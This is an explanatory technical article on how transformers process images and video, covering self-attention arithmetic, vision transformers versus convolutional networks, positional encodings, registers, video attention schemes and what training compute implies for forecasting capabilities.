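# Transformers for images and video, and what they imply for forecasting AI capabilities

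## Background: attention, images as data, and scale

A transformer is a neural network that treats its input as a sequence of items, called tokens, and repeatedly updates each token with information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation and reported that a transformer trained for 3.5 days on eight graphics chips beat every earlier system on a standard English-to-German test. The paper ended with a plan to try the design on images, audio and video. Transformers now underlie most systems that recognise, describe and generate images and video, which raises the question of whether past progress in text is a guide to progress in vision. Answering it takes some knowledge of how the network works, what kind of data an image is, and how researchers measure the size of a training run.

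### Tokens, embeddings and self-attention

In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. The 2017 translation system had a shared English and German vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. A network can only do arithmetic, so it keeps a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector (an ordered list of numbers, 512 of them in the smaller 2017 model) and is usually called an embedding. Training adjusts the embeddings along with everything else in the network. An image has no vocabulary, but the later steps need only a list of vectors of equal length, which the vision transformer makes from small squares of the image.

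Self-attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first. The value is the content that the second token contributes. With all the queries stacked into a matrix Q, the keys into K and the values into V, the whole operation is

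softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ is a table of dot products, one for every pair of tokens (to take a dot product, multiply the matching entries of two vectors and add up the results). The softmax function exponentiates each score in a row and divides by the row's total, which turns the row into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then takes a weighted average of the values. As for the √d, Vaswani and colleagues point out that the dot product of two random vectors has a variance that grows with d. They suspected that, without the division, large scores would push the softmax into a region where the gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the network, almost vanish.

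The textbook chapter *Self-Attention* has an example small enough to check by hand. Take three tokens with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Let the query and key matrices leave the vectors as they are, and let the value matrix double the second number, so that the values are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2). The first token's query, (1, 0), has dot products of 1, 0 and 1 with the three keys. Division by √2 gives 0.707, 0 and 0.707. The exponentials of these are 2.028, 1 and 2.028, and dividing each by their sum, 5.056, gives weights of 0.401, 0.198 and 0.401. The first token's new vector is therefore

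0.401 × (1, 0) + 0.198 × (0, 2) + 0.401 × (1, 2) = (0.802, 1.198).

| Token | Scores divided by √2 | Attention weights | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.707, 0, 0.707 | 0.401, 0.198, 0.401 | (0.802, 1.198) |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0.707, 0.707 | 0.198, 0.401, 0.401 | (0.599, 1.604) |
| (1, 1) | 0.707, 0.707, 1.414 | 0.248, 0.248, 0.503 | (0.752, 1.503) |

The first token began with nothing in its second slot. It now has 1.198 there, all of it from the other two tokens.

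A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer runs several of these operations, called "heads", in parallel with separate matrices (the smaller 2017 model has eight per layer), then passes every token separately through a small feed-forward network. Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which blocks each token from drawing on later ones. Without it, a model in training could copy the word it was supposed to predict.

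### No order, no distance, and a quadratic bill

The worked example did not use the tokens' positions, so swapping the first two tokens only swaps the first two output vectors. *Positional Information*, a chapter of the open textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the proof. Reordering the tokens reorders the rows and columns of the score table in the same way. Softmax works row by row, so the weights are reordered too, and each token still averages the same values with the same weights. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" therefore yield the same vectors in a different order, and so do the squares of a cut-up photograph before and after shuffling.

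The remedy is to supply position as extra information. Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a vector of sines and cosines that differs from position to position. Most open-weight language models now rotate the queries and keys instead, by an angle proportional to position, so that the score depends on how far apart two tokens are. However, a text generator with a causal mask and more than one layer can tell the order of tokens without any added positions. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) traces this finding back to work from 2019. The mask lets the first token draw on one token, the second on two, and so on, and later layers can pick up the difference. An image network in which every square draws on every other has no mask, so it can't tell order this way.

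Attention also has no built-in notion of distance. The first token and the thousandth exchange information in a single step, just as two neighbours do. This is useful in language, where a verb may depend on a word far back in the sentence. But it also means that an untrained network has no tendency to group adjacent pixels in a photograph, even though they usually belong to the same object.

Comparing every token with every other also takes a lot of computation. A sequence of n tokens needs n² scores, so doubling its length quadruples the work. Memory can grow the same way. At two bytes per score, *Self-Attention* gives the size of one table of scores as 8 mebibytes for 2,048 tokens and 2 gibibytes for 32,768. A network with 32 layers of 16 heads has 512 such tables, and storing them all during training would take 1,024 gibibytes at the longer length, far more than one chip holds. A method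 named FlashAttention computes the table in tiles to avoid storing all of it, which solves the memory problem but doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. Other methods compare only some of the pairs.

The quadratic growth in attention scores hardly mattered for the sentences transformers processed in 2017, because a sentence had fewer tokens than each token's vector had entries. But even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. With one token per pixel, each head in each layer would compute about 2.5 billion scores. Ten such frames of video would make the sequence ten times as long and require a hundred times as many scores.

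### Convolution and what it takes for granted

To a computer a colour photograph is a grid with three numbers at every pixel, for the intensity of red, green and blue. Before transformers, the standard way to process such a grid was the convolutional network. Its basic part is a filter, a small square of learned weights, often three by three. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum into an output grid. Then it moves the filter along by one pixel and does the same again. For a single-colour image x and a filter K, the output at row i and column j is

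h(i, j) = u + Σₐ Σᵦ K(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b)

where a and b run over −1, 0 and 1 (the rows and columns of the filter) and u is a learned constant. The output is large wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. A layer has many filters, for edges, corners, textures and so on, and the next layer slides its own filters over their outputs.

The number of weights this design saves shows how much it assumes. Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* starts from a layer that links every pixel of a 1,000 by 1,000 image to every point of an equally large output, which takes 10¹² weights. If shifting the picture must shift the output and change nothing else, every position has to use the same weights, and about 4 million remain. If each output must also depend only on pixels at most one step away, 9 remain. With three colours and 64 filters, the layer has 1,792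 parameters, whatever the size of the image.

An inductive bias is an assumption built into a design before it has seen any data. One such bias is translation equivariance, which means treating a pattern such as a whisker the same way wherever it appears in an image. Another is locality, which *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) defines as the notion that neighbouring pixels are more related than distant ones. Both assumptions hold well enough for most photographs, and a network that starts with them needs fewer examples, because what it learns about whiskers in one corner applies in all the others.

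A convolutional network can relate distant parts of an image only in its later layers. A unit in the first layer covers three pixels by three, and one in the tenth layer only 21 by 21. A transformer can relate any two parts of an image in its first layer, but it has to learn from data much of what a convolutional network has by construction. It seems able to do so. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* removes even the remaining built-in locality, using single pixels as tokens and position embeddings that start out random, and still reports good results in recognition and generation.

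### Parameters, loss and compute

The weights in filters, embeddings and attention matrices are all parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Their count, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. In each training step, the model makes a prediction, the error is measured, and every parameter is changed slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This step is repeated a great many times. The measure of error is called the training loss. In a text model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Image models often use other measures, such as the squared difference between predicted and true numbers, so comparing a text model's loss with an image model's doesn't show which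 model is better.

Compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used an estimate that has become the standard rule of thumb, with D for the number of training tokens:

C ≈ 6ND

The factor of six comes from adding the operations in two steps of training on each token. Processing the token uses each of the N parameters in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N.

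*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University, trained a single transformer from scratch on text, images and video. The default model has 2.3 billion parameters but uses only 1.5 billion for any one token, because text and visual tokens pass through different feed-forward networks. Only the parameters in use count toward the compute estimate. The main runs covered about 1.04 trillion tokens, half of them text, so C ≈ 6 × 1.5 billion × 1.04 trillion, or roughly 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs. This excludes the separate, pretrained network that turned the images into vectors.

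The rule can underestimate the compute needed for long videos because Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation of attention scores. That computation is relatively small when the number of tokens in the sequence is well below twelve times the count of numbers in each token's vector. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, twelve times the vector length is about 12,000 tokens, which a long clip can exceed. A large vocabulary also makes the estimate less accurate for small models, though *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the factor of six held for larger models trained on three kinds of data.

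Estimates of training compute are rough. For the larger 2017 translation model, Vaswani and colleagues multiplied chip speed by training time to get 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI training runs, adds up the operations layer by layer and gets 7 × 10¹⁸, about a third as much. Forecasters can tolerate a factor of three because they compare models whose compute differs by far more. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, is the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, over four million times even the higher figure for the translation model.

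### The forecasting question

Tracking parameters, data and compute is useful for prediction because Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of text models fell smoothly as these grew, a pattern known as a scaling law. If one architecture serves text, images and video, does progress in text predict progress in the other two?

There are reasons to expect that it does. Image and text models run the same operations on the same chips, so a more efficient way to compute attention helps both. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that one of their formulas would also fit models that generate other kinds of data. Training on visual data also seems compatible with training on text. Tong and colleagues found that adding raw video to a fixed amount of text did not harm the model's predictions of ordinary web text, and perhaps helped a little.

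But a shared architecture doesn't necessarily mean shared learning. In the same study, giving text and vision separate feed-forward networks improved results in both. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) examined trained models that contain many small subnetworks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token. It found that many experts handle mostly image tokens or mostly text tokens. If much of a model's skill with text sits in parts that image tokens rarely reach, that skill could grow without improving the model's skill with images.

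Vision and language may also need different amounts of training data. Tong and colleagues found vision "significantly more data-hungry than language", and they say the scaling relationship between the two is poorly understood. One reason is that most multimodal models start from a trained language model, which makes it hard to separate what they learned from visual training from what they had already learned from text.

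Even if loss fell along a curve of the same shape in text and in vision, comparable skills could arrive years apart. If a visual skill needed a hundred times the compute of its counterpart in text, and the compute used in the largest training runs grew tenfold every two years, the visual skill would arrive four years later. A forecaster who knew only the text curve could not predict that delay.

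## How an image becomes a sequence of patches

The vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into small squares, called patches, and uses them as tokens, which takes less computation than using every pixel. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced it in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They changed the text transformer as little as they could, so that existing code would work on images almost unchanged. Their results helped move the field away from convolutional networks, although later experiments suggest that attention got too much of the credit.

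### From pixels to a label

Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16. The image divides into 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all. In general, an image of H by W pixels with patches of side P gives

N = HW / P²

tokens. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values apiece, and flattening writes these out as one list of 768 numbers. Nothing is lost at this stage, since 196 lists of 768 numbers hold exactly as many values as the image did.

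The network then multiplies each list by a learned matrix E to produce a vector of the length the transformer uses. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three original models, that length is also 768. The resulting vector, called the patch embedding, plays the same role as a word embedding in a text model. Every patch goes through the same matrix, so this step is a convolution with filters 16 pixels wide that move 16 pixels at a time. It has about 590,000 of ViT-Base's 86 million weights.

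Two learned additions complete the input:

z₀ = [c; x₁E; x₂E; …; x₁₉₆E] + T

Here x₁ to x₁₉₆ are the flattened patches. The vector c is the class token, an extra token that belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image. T is a table with one learned vector for each position, with positions numbered row by row from the top left. The table starts out random, so the network must learn from data that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

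The model learns the grid layout of the patches during training. In the trained table of position vectors, nearby patches have similar vectors, and so do patches in the same row or column. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried separate vectors for rows and columns, and vectors for the distance between patches. In a test with only five labelled examples per class, the plain table gave 64.2% accuracy and each alternative gave 64.0%. They guess that a 14 by 14 grid is small enough to learn with any of these methods. With no position information, accuracy was still 61.4%, so a good deal of object recognition seems to depend on which patches are present rather than where they are.

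The tokens next pass through a stack of identical blocks, 12 of them in ViT-Base. Each block does two things:

z′ = z + attention(norm(z))

z_next = z′ + MLP(norm(z′))

The norm step rescales each token's vector to a standard range, and MLP stands for the block's feed-forward network. The attention and MLP steps each add their output to their input, so a block adjusts the tokens rather than replacing them. There is no causal mask, so any patch can draw on any other from the first block onward. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far attention reached and found that some heads in the lowest layers already averaged over most of the image, while others attended to nearby patches, much as the first layers of a convolutional network do.

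To classify the image, the network multiplies the class token's final vector by one more matrix to get a score for each class. Using the average of all the patch vectors instead works equally well, although a first attempt did very badly because of the learning rate (the size of the training steps). Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) argued in *Going deeper with Image Transformers* that with a class token, the same weights have to both relate patches to one another and summarise them. They got better results by adding the class token only for the last two layers, where it takes in information from the patches and the patch vectors no longer change.

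### What resolution costs

With 196 patches, each head compares 196² = 38,416 pairs of tokens in every layer (the class token adds a few hundred more). That is 65,536 times fewer than if each pixel were a token. Doubling the side of the image to 448 pixels quadruples the number of pixels. If the patches stay the same size, the number of tokens also quadruples, to 784, and the number of pairs grows sixteenfold, to 614,656.

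The total bill grows much less than sixteenfold, because comparing pairs is only a small part of the work. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, give the cost of one attention layer, for n tokens with vectors of length C, as

4nC² + 2n²C

multiply-and-add steps. The first term covers the query, key and value matrices and an output matrix. The second covers the scores and the weighted average. The feed-forward network adds another 8nC². For the twelve layers of ViT-Base this comes to 17.4 billion steps at 224 pixels and 77.9 billion at 448, or 4.5 times as many. The quadratic term accounts for 4% of the total at the lower resolution and 15% at the higher one. Its share falls as models get wider, a point that Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Patch n' Pack*, use to defend long sequences of patches.

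Smaller patches increase compute, as larger images do, because they produce more tokens. "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" (Dosovitskiy et al.) reports results for ViT-Base with patches of 32 pixels and of 16, which give 49 and 196 tokens for a 224-pixel image. The two versions have almost the same number of parameters, but the smaller patches raised training compute from 55 to 224 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOPs). Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, rose from 80.7% to 84.2%. A forecaster who tracked only parameter counts would have missed the reason for this improvement. The paper suggests that compute may predict performance better than the number of parameters does.

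### Vision transformers against convolutional networks

A ViT has to learn from data what a convolutional network assumes from the start, so it should need more images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested this with three sets of labelled photographs. ImageNet has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, ImageNet-21k has 14 million, and JFT-300M, a collection internal to Google, has 303 million. After this first stage, known as pretraining, they fine-tuned every model on ImageNet, which means training it a little further on the task of interest. These are the accuracies with 16-pixel patches:

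| Pretraining data | ViT-Base (86M parameters) | ViT-Large (307M parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.91% | 76.53% |
| ImageNet-21k | 83.97% | 85.15% |
| JFT-300M | 84.15% | 87.12% |

On ImageNet alone, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and both trailed ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time. With JFT-300M, the order reversed. The same reversal appeared on random subsets of JFT, where a small ViT did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when both were trained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more.

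The claim about compute rests on a controlled comparison of seven ResNets, six ViTs and five hybrids, all pretrained on JFT-300M. The ViTs needed about two to four times less compute than the ResNets to reach the same average accuracy over five datasets after fine-tuning. For example, ViT-Large reached 87.12% on ImageNet with 1,567 exaFLOPs, while the largest ResNet took 3,306 exaFLOPs to reach 87.22%. The hybrids, which put a ResNet in front of the transformer, did slightly better than the ViTs when little compute was used, but this advantage vanished in larger models.

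The weakness on small datasets came partly from the training method. Liu and colleagues list ViT-Base at 77.9% accuracy and the same network, at the same resolution, at 83.1% with a training recipe named DeiT, both trained only on ImageNet. Touvron and colleagues then trained deeper networks. They multiplied the output of each block by learned weights that start near zero, so that a deep network begins by passing its input through almost unchanged. Their best model reached 86.5% without any outside images, nearly the accuracy ViT-Large reached with 303 million extra photographs.

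The compute advantage has not held up well either. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, pointed out that many papers compare ViTs with the original ResNet, an old design, and that convolutional networks had never had the training budgets of the largest ViTs. They took NFNets, a purely convolutional family published at about the same time as the first ViT papers, and changed nothing except simple settings such as the learning rate. They pretrained them on JFT-4B, about 4 billion labelled images, with budgets from 400 to 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. The loss fell steadily with compute, as it does for language models. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the largest network compared with published ViTs as follows:

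| Model | Kind | ImageNet accuracy | Pretraining, TPU-v4 core hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | ViT | 90.2% | 120,000 (estimate) |
| SoViT-400m/14 | ViT | 90.3% | 130,000 (estimate) |
| ViT-G/14 | ViT | 90.45% | 280,000 (estimate) |

A further adjustment to fine-tuning brought the NFNet to 90.4%.

This comparison draws on separate papers and is not a controlled experiment. The ViTs were trained on an earlier version of the dataset, with 3 billion images, and Smith and colleagues estimated the ViTs' TPU-v4 hours from the speed of the original code. NFNets were designed with the TPU-v4 in mind. On the older TPU-v3, the same network would need roughly 250,000 core hours (printed as "250" in the paper, evidently omitting a "k"), compared with 210,000 for ViT-g and 230,000 for SoViT. The two designs are therefore about level, and which is slightly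 ahead depends on the hardware.

The result is similar for smaller models. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet for both ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and a well-trained ViT of the same size. ConvNeXt-B uses slightly less compute per image.

But accuracy on ImageNet is a narrow measure, and the designs differ on other tasks. *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a convolutional network and a ViT on the same 2.1 million three-dimensional medical scans and tested them on 108 datasets. The convolutional network was better at segmentation, where the model must trace the outline of an organ or tumour. The ViT was better at retrieving similar scans and writing reports, tasks in which the pretrained network usually stays fixed and another component uses its output. The ViT also ranked first in classification, though its lead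 over the best competing models was within the margin of error.

There is little evidence, then, that attention itself made image recognition better. The 2020 result showed that transformers beat ResNets given enough data, not that they beat convolutional networks in general, and Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed model. The stronger case for the ViT is practical. It accepts sequences of any length, and it outputs a sequence of vectors that a language model can take in alongside words. For forecasting, this is a reason not to treat a change of architecture as a jump in capability when the newer models also had more data and better training.

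### Windows: bringing locality back

The plain ViT was awkward for tasks such as finding every object in a picture or labelling every pixel, because the fine detail they need requires small patches and therefore many tokens. Liu and colleagues designed the Swin Transformer for such tasks. It starts with patches of 4 by 4 pixels, which makes 3,136 tokens from a 224-pixel image. Comparing all of them would take 9.8 million pairs. Swin instead divides the grid into 64 windows of 7 by 7 patches and compares tokens only within a window, which takes 153,664 pairs. For n tokens with C channels each, the quadratic term 2n²C becomes 2 × 49 × nC, so this part of the computation grows in proportion to the area of the image.

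Fixed windows would prevent information from crossing their borders, so every second layer shifts the windows by three patches. Without the shift, a small Swin model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.2%, and its object detection score fell from 50.5 to 47.7. The network also merges each two-by-two group of neighbouring tokens at three points. Later layers therefore work on a coarser grid with longer vectors, as in a convolutional network.

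Swin improved on the plain ViT at object detection, a task it was designed for. In one detection system, it scored 50.5 against 48.0 for a plain ViT of similar size, and processed 15.3 images a second against 10.4. It did so by restoring locality and a hierarchy of scales, two assumptions that the ViT had dropped. Liu and colleagues found that a bias toward treating patterns alike wherever they appear is still preferable for general-purpose vision.

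### Registers: somewhere to put global information

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) identifies a flaw in large ViTs. In DINOv2, a ViT from Meta, about 2% of the output tokens had vectors roughly ten times longer than the rest. These outliers appeared mostly on background patches that looked like their neighbours, and only in larger models after enough training.

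To find out what the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. These models predicted a patch's position correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. Outliers did better on tasks that depend on the whole image. A classifier correctly identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time from one outlier, compared with 17.1% from one ordinary token. The network was apparently overwriting patches that held little of interest and using the space to store information about the whole image.

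The remedy is to add a few learned tokens, usually four, that don't correspond to any patch and that the network discards at the end. Adding these tokens, called registers, eliminated the outliers. Classification accuracy hardly changed (from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2), but a method that finds objects from the model's patch features, without any labels, improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one benchmark. The same method got slightly worse with OpenCLIP, a model trained on captioned images. Retraining may not be necessary. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the outliers to a small set of neurons and added registers to finished models, with results comparable to those of trained registers.

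### Native resolution and two-dimensional rotary positions

The original ViT takes a square image of fixed size, but most photographs are not square, and shrinking a page of text to 224 by 224 pixels makes it unreadable. A larger image has more patches than the position table has rows, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues used interpolation to stretch the table over the larger grid. Another workaround is to cut a large image into tiles of the size the encoder accepts.

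Dehghani and colleagues instead kept each image's own shape and packed the patches of several images into one long sequence, with a mask that stops patches of different images from exchanging information. They replaced the single table of position vectors with one set for columns and another for rows and added the two, so the model can handle combinations of row and column that did not appear in training. Their model, NaViT, matched the best comparable ViT with a quarter of the compute. Most of that saving came from mixing in small images and leaving out some patches at random, which packing made possible, rather than from preserving the images' shapes. The large version processed five times as many images on the same compute budget.

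Rotary positions do away with the table. The network rotates queries and keys as language models do, but an image needs two coordinates. Treat each pair of numbers in a query or key as one complex number, and multiply it by

e^{i(αx + βy)}

for a patch in column x and row y. When the network compares patches at (x, y) and (x′, y′), the rotations combine into e^{i(α(x − x′) + β(y − y′))}, which depends only on how far apart the patches are in each direction. In the simpler version, half of the number pairs encode only columns and the other half only rows. Heo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, let the network learn both α and β for every pair, so that it can also represent diagonal directions. They trained small ViTs on 224-pixel images and tested them at other sizes:

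| Side of test image, pixels | 96 | 224 | 384 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned position table | 35.4% | 80.4% | 79.4% | 75.4% |
| Rotary positions | 55.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | 79.1% |
| Both | 58.5% | 80.9% | 81.7% | 78.5% |

Using a position table or rotary positions makes almost no difference at the image size used in training. At other sizes the table does much worse, while a model with rotary positions improves on images larger than any it trained on. Rotary positions account for about 0.01% of the total computation. They also raised a larger model's object detection score from 49.4 to 51.2.

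Rotary position encoding acts only inside the attention step, so the patch vectors carry no position when they enter the network. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows this in Qwen2-VL, whose encoder uses only rotary positions. A simple classifier, trained to tell whether a square was in the first, second or third place in a row, did no better than chance on the input vectors. The position information emerged over the first five layers and was complete by the tenth.

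### Vision encoders in 2025 and 2026

Most vision-language models, which answer questions about images, use a network called a vision encoder to turn each image into vectors for the language model. Wang and colleagues observe that SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL, two widely used recent models, still encode images with essentially the original ViT. They updated the design with rotary positions, registers and several refinements from language models, which raised ImageNet accuracy from 83.8% to 84.2% at the same model size and nearly the same compute. The effects of the changes were not simply additive, since ordinary registers slightly reduced accuracy until they got their own rotary positions.

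The main changes are in size and the handling of resolution. *DINOv3* (2025), Meta's successor to DINOv2, describes a ViT trained without labels that has 6.7 billion parameters, six times as many as DINOv2. It uses 16-pixel patches, four registers, and rotary positions instead of the learned table. Training randomly stretches or shrinks the coordinates by up to a factor of two to prepare the model for different resolutions. Because the model computes positions from coordinates, users can also place patches on a denser, overlapping grid without stretching a table. *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass* (2026) does this to get finer detail from the trained model.

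Other developers adapt an existing encoder. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) starts from SigLIP, interpolates its position embeddings, adds two-dimensional rotary positions and packs images as NaViT does. According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), such encoders can take an image at or near its original resolution if its sides are multiples of the patch size. None of these designs uses Swin's windows, perhaps because memory-saving attention and wider models have made full attention practical at the resolutions in use.

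Token counts now vary widely. *Patch-wise semantic enrichment via residual rotation for vision-language models* (2026) still feeds DINOv3 images 224 pixels on a side, which gives 196 patches, and SigLIP images 384 pixels on a side, which gives 576. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026), an IBM model for searching documents, uses between 576 and 2,880 patches per page and passes on one token for every four patches. At 2,880 patches, its encoder compares over 200 times as many pairs as the original ViT did, even though the page is only 0.74 megapixels. How well a model reads small print therefore depends partly on how many tokens its developer is willing to have the model process.

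A model can also skip the encoder and feed patches straight into the language model through a small learned projection. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) tested this. After 4 trillion training tokens, the version without an encoder averaged about 38 on tests that combine images and text, against 45.3 with a pretrained ViT. Scores on text alone were almost identical, at 52.6 and 52.8. In a separate comparison, a ViT that started from random weights scored only 1.3 points higher than the projection on the image tests. The setups may not be fully comparable, but most of the seven-point gap seems to come from the encoder's pretraining rather than its architecture.

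## How attention is extended to video

A video is a series of images, so the simplest way to feed one to a transformer is to cut every frame into patches and put all the patches in one sequence. A clip of sixteen frames, which lasts 0.64 seconds at 25 frames a second, gives 16 × 196 = 3,136 tokens if each frame is 224 by 224 pixels. In joint attention, every token draws on every other token in the clip, so each head scores 3,136² (about 9.8 million) pairs in every layer, 256 times as many as for a single frame.

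There are two ways to reduce this computation. The video transformers of 2021 mostly limited which tokens the network compares. Models that process hour-long videos in 2026 mostly limit how many frames they use, and this determines what they miss.

### Tubelets

Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *ViViT*, a video transformer from Google, reduced the number of tokens by extending each patch through time. They call the result a tubelet. One that covers 16 by 16 pixels over two frames holds 16 × 16 × 2 × 3 = 1,536 numbers, which a learned matrix turns into a single token. A clip of T frames, cut into tubelets t frames deep and P pixels wide, gives

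N = (T / t) × (HW / P²)

tokens. Thirty-two frames therefore yield the same 3,136 tokens as sixteen frames cut up separately. The drawback is that one matrix multiplication has to summarise whatever changes within a tubelet.

Video datasets were too small to train such a network from scratch, so Arnab and colleagues started from a ViT trained on photographs. The ViT's patch matrix covers only one frame, while a tubelet matrix covers several, and the choice of starting weights for the tubelet matrix made a large difference to accuracy on Kinetics-400, about 267,000 ten-second YouTube clips showing 400 human actions. Random weights gave 73.2%. Copying the image weights to every frame and dividing by the number of frames gave 77.6%. Putting the image weights on the middle frame and zeros elsewhere gave 79.2%, perhaps because the network then starts out as a working image model and gradually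 learns to use the other frames. Cutting patches from separate frames instead of tubelets, with the same number of tokens, gave 78.5%, so using tubelets mattered less than how their weights were initialized.

### Dividing attention between space and time

Bertasius, Wang and Torresani (2021), in *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?*, kept separate frames and split the attention step in two. In their model, TimeSformer, each patch first draws on the patches at the same position in every frame, then on the patches in its own frame. With 16 frames, that is 16 + 196 = 212 comparisons per token instead of 3,136. The total falls from 9.8 million pairs to about 665,000, roughly 15 times fewer. (The class token adds two comparisons per patch.)

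Any patch can still influence any other within one block, through an intermediate patch. However, the network can't directly compare patches at different positions in different frames. A ball crossing the picture occupies a new patch in each frame, so the temporal step compares it with whatever was at that position in earlier frames.

Bertasius and colleagues tested several attention schemes on clips of eight frames, taking one frame in every 32. They used Kinetics and Something-Something V2, a set of short clips in which people handle everyday objects. The classes in Something-Something V2 have similar objects and backgrounds, so a model has to recognise the motion, such as pushing something from left to right.

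| Attention in TimeSformer | Parameters | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each frame only | 85.9M | 76.9% | 36.6% |
| Joint | 85.9M | 77.4% | 58.5% |
| Divided | 121.4M | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Nearby patches, then a sparse sample of the clip | 121.4M | 75.9% | 56.3% |
| Time, width and height in turn | 156.8M | 73.5% | 56.2% |

Divided attention performed better than joint attention, but it also had 41% more parameters because it uses separate matrices for space and time. Bertasius and colleagues attribute its advantage to this larger capacity. Divided attention's practical benefit was clearer, since joint attention ran out of memory at 32 frames or at 448 pixels a side, while a version with divided attention could process 96 frames.

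### Factorised encoders

ViViT's factorised encoder goes further by handling time in a separate network. A spatial transformer processes the tokens from each time step separately and condenses them into one vector. A second, smaller transformer relates these vectors. For 16 time steps, the first stage compares 16 × 196² = 614,656 pairs per layer and the second only 16² = 256. Arnab and colleagues compared this design with joint attention and two ways of dividing it, using 32 frames and the same tubelets for each. Epic Kitchens is a set of cooking videos filmed from the cook's point of view.

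| ViViT variant | Kinetics-400 | Epic Kitchens | Billions of operations | Time per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint attention | 80.0% | 43.1% | 455 | 58.9 ms |
| Factorised encoder | 78.8% | 43.7% | 284 | 17.4 ms |
| Space, then time, in each block | 77.4% | 39.1% | 372 | 31.7 ms |
| Half the heads for space, half for time | 76.3% | 39.5% | 277 | 22.9 ms |
| Spatial encoder, then a plain average | 75.8% | 38.8% | 284 | 17.3 ms |

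Here, dividing attention within each block did worse than joint attention, the reverse of TimeSformer's result. The two studies used different clip lengths and training methods, so they don't settle which form of attention is more accurate.

The table also shows that dividing attention cut the number of pairs by a factor of 15 but the number of operations by only 18%, although the running time fell by almost half. By the formula for an attention layer's operations, comparing pairs accounts for about 181 billion of joint attention's 455 billion operations. The rest is work on individual tokens, which divided attention does not reduce and in fact increases by adding a second set of attention matrices. To save much more, a model has to process fewer tokens.

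The factorised encoder was efficient enough to process longer clips. With a larger backbone, joint attention ran out of memory beyond 48 frames, while the factorised encoder handled 128, enough to cover a whole Kinetics clip when sampling every second frame. Accuracy rose with the number of frames.

### Windows over space and time

Swin's windows, like patches, extend to video by adding a time dimension. *Video Swin Transformer* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2021) uses tubelets of 4 by 4 pixels over two frames, which turn a 32-frame clip into 16 × 56 × 56 = 50,176 tokens. Joint attention over all of them would need 2.5 billion token pairs per head. Limiting attention to windows of 8 time steps by 7 by 7 patches, or 392 tokens each, reduces this to 19.7 million. Every second layer shifts the windows in time as well as space.

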